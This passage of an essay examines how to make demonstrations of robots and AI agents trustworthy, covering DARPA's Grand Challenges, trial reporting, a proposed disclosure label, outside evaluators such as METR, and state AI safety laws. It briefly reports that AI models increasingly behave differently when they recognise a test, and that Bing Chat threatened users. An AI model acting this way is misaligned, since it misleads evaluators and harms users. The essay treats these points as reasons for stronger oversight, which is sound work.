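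Securities law rarely covers a misleading demonstration that employees give to their own chief executive. Rule 10b-5 applies only in connection with buying or selling securities, and an executive deciding whether to keep funding a project isn't trading any. If Uber's engineers had rigged a ride to impress Dara Khosrowshahi, he could have fired them, but they would not have committed securities fraud just by misleading him. An employee who faked results to collect a bonus might in principle be guilty of wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money by deception, but it would be much harder to prosecute one who only wanted to save the project.

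A staged demonstration that deceives the chief executive can also mislead investors if the executive repeats the false claim in public. The executive's statement is then false but sincere, and the engineers who know the truth have told investors nothing. Courts differ on when they will combine one employee's knowledge with another's statement to find that the company committed fraud. Investors could therefore have a much weaker case than if the chief executive had lied, even if they lost as much money.

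## What makes a demonstration trustworthy?

Courts usually judge a misleading demonstration years after people have acted on it. An audience can learn more during the demonstration if someone outside the company controls part of it, or if the company discloses what it controlled. No single safeguard is enough, because each fixes one weakness but leaves another that the company can exploit.

### Letting someone else choose the task

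A maker that picks its own task can avoid whatever its system does badly, as Cruise did with its list of streets. In March 2004 DARPA, the agency behind the Autonomous Land Vehicle, took that choice away by holding a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. It planned to give the teams the route only two hours before the start. The team whose vehicle finished the 142-mile course fastest, within ten hours, would win $1 million. Earlier robot demonstrations had generally covered no more than five miles on a closed course, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association.

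None of the driverless vehicles finished the 2004 Grand Challenge. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists where and why each one stopped. The best one left the road on a mountain switchback after 7.4 miles. A football-sized rock stopped another, and a third flipped over at its first right-angled turn.

Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* (2004) reflects how the press saw the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, but the race revealed reliability problems that the qualifying round had hidden. Earlier that week, eight vehicles had finished a 1.4-mile obstacle course at a California speedway, which would have impressed a visitor who saw nothing else. Even a vehicle that finishes such a course 99% of the time would get through 142 miles of similar ground only about 36% of the time.

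The failure was also useful because it was public. DARPA published the teams' technical papers and its list of what went wrong, so any engineer could see which problems to work on. DARPA (2014) recalls that it announced a second race one day after the first. Applications rose from 106 to 195, and in October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course in Nevada, four of them within ten hours. The improvement had other causes besides publicity. DARPA had doubled the prize, some teams had been working on their vehicles for two years or more, and the course was different.

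DARPA took more care over secrecy the second time. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it had closed the area to teams ten weeks before the race and given each team the exact route two hours before its start. The route came as a computer file of 2,935 GPS points, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. The file gave the vehicles their route, but they still had to stay on the trail and avoid obstacles that their engineers had not rehearsed.

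Teams can still prepare for a task they haven't seen. DARPA's experts listed "multiterabyte terrain data collection" as a notable technique of 2004, which suggests that somebody had tried to map far more desert than the race would use. Organisers can also be lenient. Popular Science reported that when a high-school team's car swerved towards the grandstands in 2004, the organisers gave the team time to fix its software and try again, and the car then knocked over a concrete barrier. DARPA's list of results records only that the car hit a wall and omits the second chance.

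The 2005 race cost about $7.8 million plus the $2 million prize. Most makers can get much of the benefit for almost nothing by asking a customer to bring a task. They can lose that benefit if they invite a friendly customer, find out the task in advance, or keep trying until they succeed, as Google's engineers did on the ten routes set by the company's founders.

### Reporting every attempt

DARPA's qualifying round in 2005 shows how much the number of attempts matters. Each of 43 teams had at least three chances to complete a 2.5-mile course. Twenty-three teams finished at least one run, but only five finished all three. Any of the 23 could have made a video of a successful run that looked as good as one from those five.

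Robotics researchers often report too few trials to be informative. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, found that papers typically report 10 to 20 real-world trials per condition without confidence intervals, which show how much chance could have affected a result. If a robot succeeds in five of ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. If it succeeds in 25 of 50, the range narrows to about 37% to 63%.

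Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) sets a much higher standard. The researchers tested whether a robot learns a new task better after training on hundreds of others. They ran 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, control program and conditions. The operators didn't know which program they were testing. They ran every program, in random order, from one starting arrangement before moving on to the next, and used a camera overlay to put the objects back in the same places.

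The researchers also filled in a yes-or-no checklist for each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people then rechecked about 27% of the trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those. The researchers disclosed a mistake in preparing the training data that they discovered only after the tests. They also reported that on one simulated task, their favoured kind of program left the robot motionless in 89 of 200 runs.

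Blind trials stop testers from favouring one program, even unconsciously, but Toyota's researchers still chose the tasks. They made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of about 50%, because differences between programs are easiest to see at that level. They also warned that they could raise or lower a success rate by changing how much the starting positions varied. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the maker says how much the conditions varied.

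*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) combined blind trials with tasks chosen by outsiders. Evaluators at seven academic institutions set up a scene and task of their choice, ran two unnamed robot control programs one after the other, and said which did better. After 612 comparisons, the resulting ranking of seven programs was closer to the ranking from an exhaustive test than a ranking based on a conventional set of 17 fixed tasks was. The comparison somewhat favors RoboArena, because the exhaustive test used tasks that RoboArena's evaluators had chosen.

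Developers can run their programs on their own servers during these tests, which protects their trade secrets. In principle, this also lets a developer change the program between tests or have a person steer the robot remotely. Atreya and colleagues mention two further weaknesses: they haven't tested whether the system can withstand evaluators who tamper with results, and developers may learn to optimise for it.

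A ranking also doesn't show whether the best robot is any good. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, collected 5,699 blind comparisons in six weeks at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, and found that every system struggled to complete tasks reliably. In a separate test, they trained control programs on 100 demonstrations of each task. On a humanoid robot, no program completed any of the five tasks, although the programs got 13% to 23% of the way on average. These were general-purpose programs, so the result doesn't prove that robot makers' own videos are misleading, but it suggests that such tasks are still hard without many retakes or specialised preparation.

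### A label for demonstrations

A developer that can't run thousands of trials can still report what it did. The label below would fit under a video and has invented entries for a robot that folds shirts and an agent that handles refunds.

| Item | Robot video | Agent demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Task, and who chose it | Fold a T-shirt; our engineers | Refund part of an order; a customer |
| Attempts | 10 planned, 10 made, 7 succeeded; the video shows the fourth | 20 planned, 20 made, 13 succeeded; the video shows the first |
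| Human help | An operator took over twice; we counted both as failures | None |
| Preparation | 200 practice folds on this table; shirt laid flat | 50 practice runs on similar orders |
| Version and test settings | Prototype, not on sale | On sale since May; ten minutes and $2 of computing per attempt |
| Switched off | Speed limit on the arms | Staff approval of refunds |
| Editing | Double speed, no cuts | Waiting time removed |
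| Most common failure | One sleeve left unfolded | Refunded the whole order |

The survey of robotic hands proposes that researchers report at least the number of successes and trials, the results for each task and how they measured uncertainty. A label for the public also needs to disclose human help and editing, which caused much of the trouble with the Optimus and Gemini demonstrations.

The easiest way to cheat is to call every failed take "practice", so the label includes the number of attempts the maker planned. If a start-up tells an investor on Monday that it will film ten attempts on Tuesday, it can't quietly film forty. It could still lie, but "7 of 10 succeeded" is a specific claim about past events, which a former employee or a court could disprove much more easily than the vague impression a video leaves.

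Nobody seems to have tested a label like this on investors. Experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin give some reason to expect it to help, because their players were too trusting when others stayed silent. An empty line on a familiar label would make an omission easier to notice. The same researchers found that people misread complicated disclosures, so the label should be short and look the same for every company.

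### Letting outsiders test the system

A label depends on the maker's honesty, but an outside test can catch a maker that is dishonest or mistaken. Wohnig and colleagues propose running AI benchmarks like school examinations. Organisers would keep the questions secret and run every model in the same sealed computing environment. Before each test, they would publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers, which would reveal any later changes. After each round, they would retire some questions and publish them so that others could look for errors.

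Secret questions protect against contamination, but somebody has to keep writing new ones. They also give the organisers a lot of power, since outsiders can't inspect a live test for bias. If the model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can record the questions as they arrive. The sealed environment prevents this only if the developer hands over its model. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that this has become more common.

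Some questions require access to a company's internal records and unreleased models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

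Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate in a report about speeding up AI research, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors.

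METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than an unexplained gap, because readers can tell which conclusions they are taking on trust. Redactions need not be so heavy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

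In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside auditors can't replace public evidence yet, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against agreed rules without publishing every invoice, but an AI evaluator has to decide both what counts as good evidence and whether the company has it, so other experts need to see the evidence too.

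In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. The public wording was defensible, but readers without access to the private version could not tell how close to twofold the company thought the speedup was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

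METR had been blunter that May in a review of Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and whose questions were too crude. METR used its right to publish for criticism as well as praise, which makes its favourable findings more credible.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Still, the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and they can't do this kind of work if the company stops inviting them. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, an AI company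 that was in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Sharing secrets also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys to publicly available AI models, and in May they tried and failed to reach its internal data. It believes they got no sensitive information.

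### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company learns much from employees, who may be unsure what they are allowed to say. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

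The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts can be partly true, since an employee may have permission to talk to an evaluator but still share something the company wanted to withhold. An outsider can't tell whether that happened here without seeing the messages and the policies. But employees who don't know where the limit is will tend to say less than they are allowed to, and the evaluator won't know what it missed.

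Companies and evaluators could avoid some of this by agreeing in writing before the work starts. The agreement should list the systems and records the evaluator will see, specify what employees may discuss, and set a publication date that doesn't depend on the results. It should also allow redactions only for the reasons it lists, and let the evaluator disclose publicly if the company ends access early.

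### What executives can ask

A chief executive has an advantage over most audiences, because the people giving the demonstration work for them. An internal review could follow five steps:

1. See the failures first. Ask for the log of every run in the past month, pick several failures at random and watch the recordings before seeing a success.
2. Ask for the success rate, the number of attempts behind it and how often a person intervened.
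3. Have someone outside the team bring three cases that the team has not seen, and run each of them once.
4. Ask what the team has switched off, slowed down or added since its last ordinary test, and who is standing by to help.
5. Ask the same thing in private of someone whose bonus does not depend on the project.

Three cases are enough to be informative. A system that succeeds on 90% of such cases will get all three right about 73% of the time, while one that succeeds on 30% will do so less than 3% of the time. The better system is therefore 27 times as likely to produce three successes.

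The fourth question would have been the most valuable one to ask at Uber, which by March 2018 had disabled hard braking and Volvo's own emergency system and removed the second safety driver. An executive might have had to ask several teams, because one engineer said that teams didn't know what others had disabled.

The best evidence for reviews like this comes from DARPA, which asked each of the 195 applicants for its 2005 race for a five-minute video of their vehicle. At least two technical staff judged every video against the same criteria. Pairs of officials then visited 118 teams for two and a half hours each and watched every vehicle make three runs over a standard course of about 200 metres. Both sets of scores correlated with how the vehicles later did in the race, though DARPA was assessing its own methods and did not say how strong the correlations were. Still, the result suggests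 that even a maker's own video can be informative if the viewer decides what it must show and may visit afterwards.

The review takes an hour or two, plus the effort of keeping a log, which a careful team should be doing anyway. Some unrehearsed cases are dangerous and should be tested on a closed course or in a simulator. A team can leave failures out of its log, and it has a strong incentive to do so if it could lose its budget over one bad run, so an executive who wants to see failures has to be willing to keep funding a project after seeing some.

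### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws requiring large developers of the most advanced AI to publish or report some of what they know about safety. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | Main duties | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
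| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

AI safety laws are meant to reduce the risk of disasters, not to check what companies tell investors about their products. SB 53 comes closest to doing both, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A developer might break that rule by falsely assuring investors that its model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon. But the rule wouldn't cover a false claim that its agent completed 97% of orders, so investors would have to rely on securities law.

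The laws also don't cover most of the companies that depend on staged demonstrations. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up like Nate would be far too small to be covered. An annual audit could reveal that a large developer had tested a model badly, but by then customers may have been using it for months.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments should require companies to produce evidence about AI's risks even before it is clear whether stricter rules are needed. Otherwise, companies choose what the public learns. Its example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. The argument also applies to demonstrations, since a regulator or investor can't prove that a company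 hides its failures if only the company has the record of them.

### Would strict rules hurt small companies?

Strict rules tend to cost large companies proportionately less because they already employ lawyers and testers. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time robot operators for their tests, more people than many robotics start-ups employ. If every failure went on a public record, a company might also stop showing unfinished work and lose the kind of early criticism that naval officers gave DARPA's planning software in Hawaii.

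These are good arguments against requiring an outside evaluation of every prototype. A revenue threshold would address the first, but it would exempt the start-ups whose claims are hardest to check. Sharing the cost of testing would also help. RoboArena gives researchers one free comparison for each one they run for others, and Nguyen and colleagues have pledged 10,000 hours of free testing to academic laboratories and partners, though most start-ups may not qualify.

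Neither argument is a strong objection to labeling demonstrations. A team that knows how many takes it filmed can fill in a label within minutes, and it can show a prototype as early as it likes if it says that it is a prototype.

The greater drawback is that a start-up admitting to seven successes in ten attempts may lose investors to a rival that shows one perfect take and discloses nothing, even if the rival's robot is worse. Investors could remove most of that disadvantage without a new law by refusing to consider unlabeled demonstrations.
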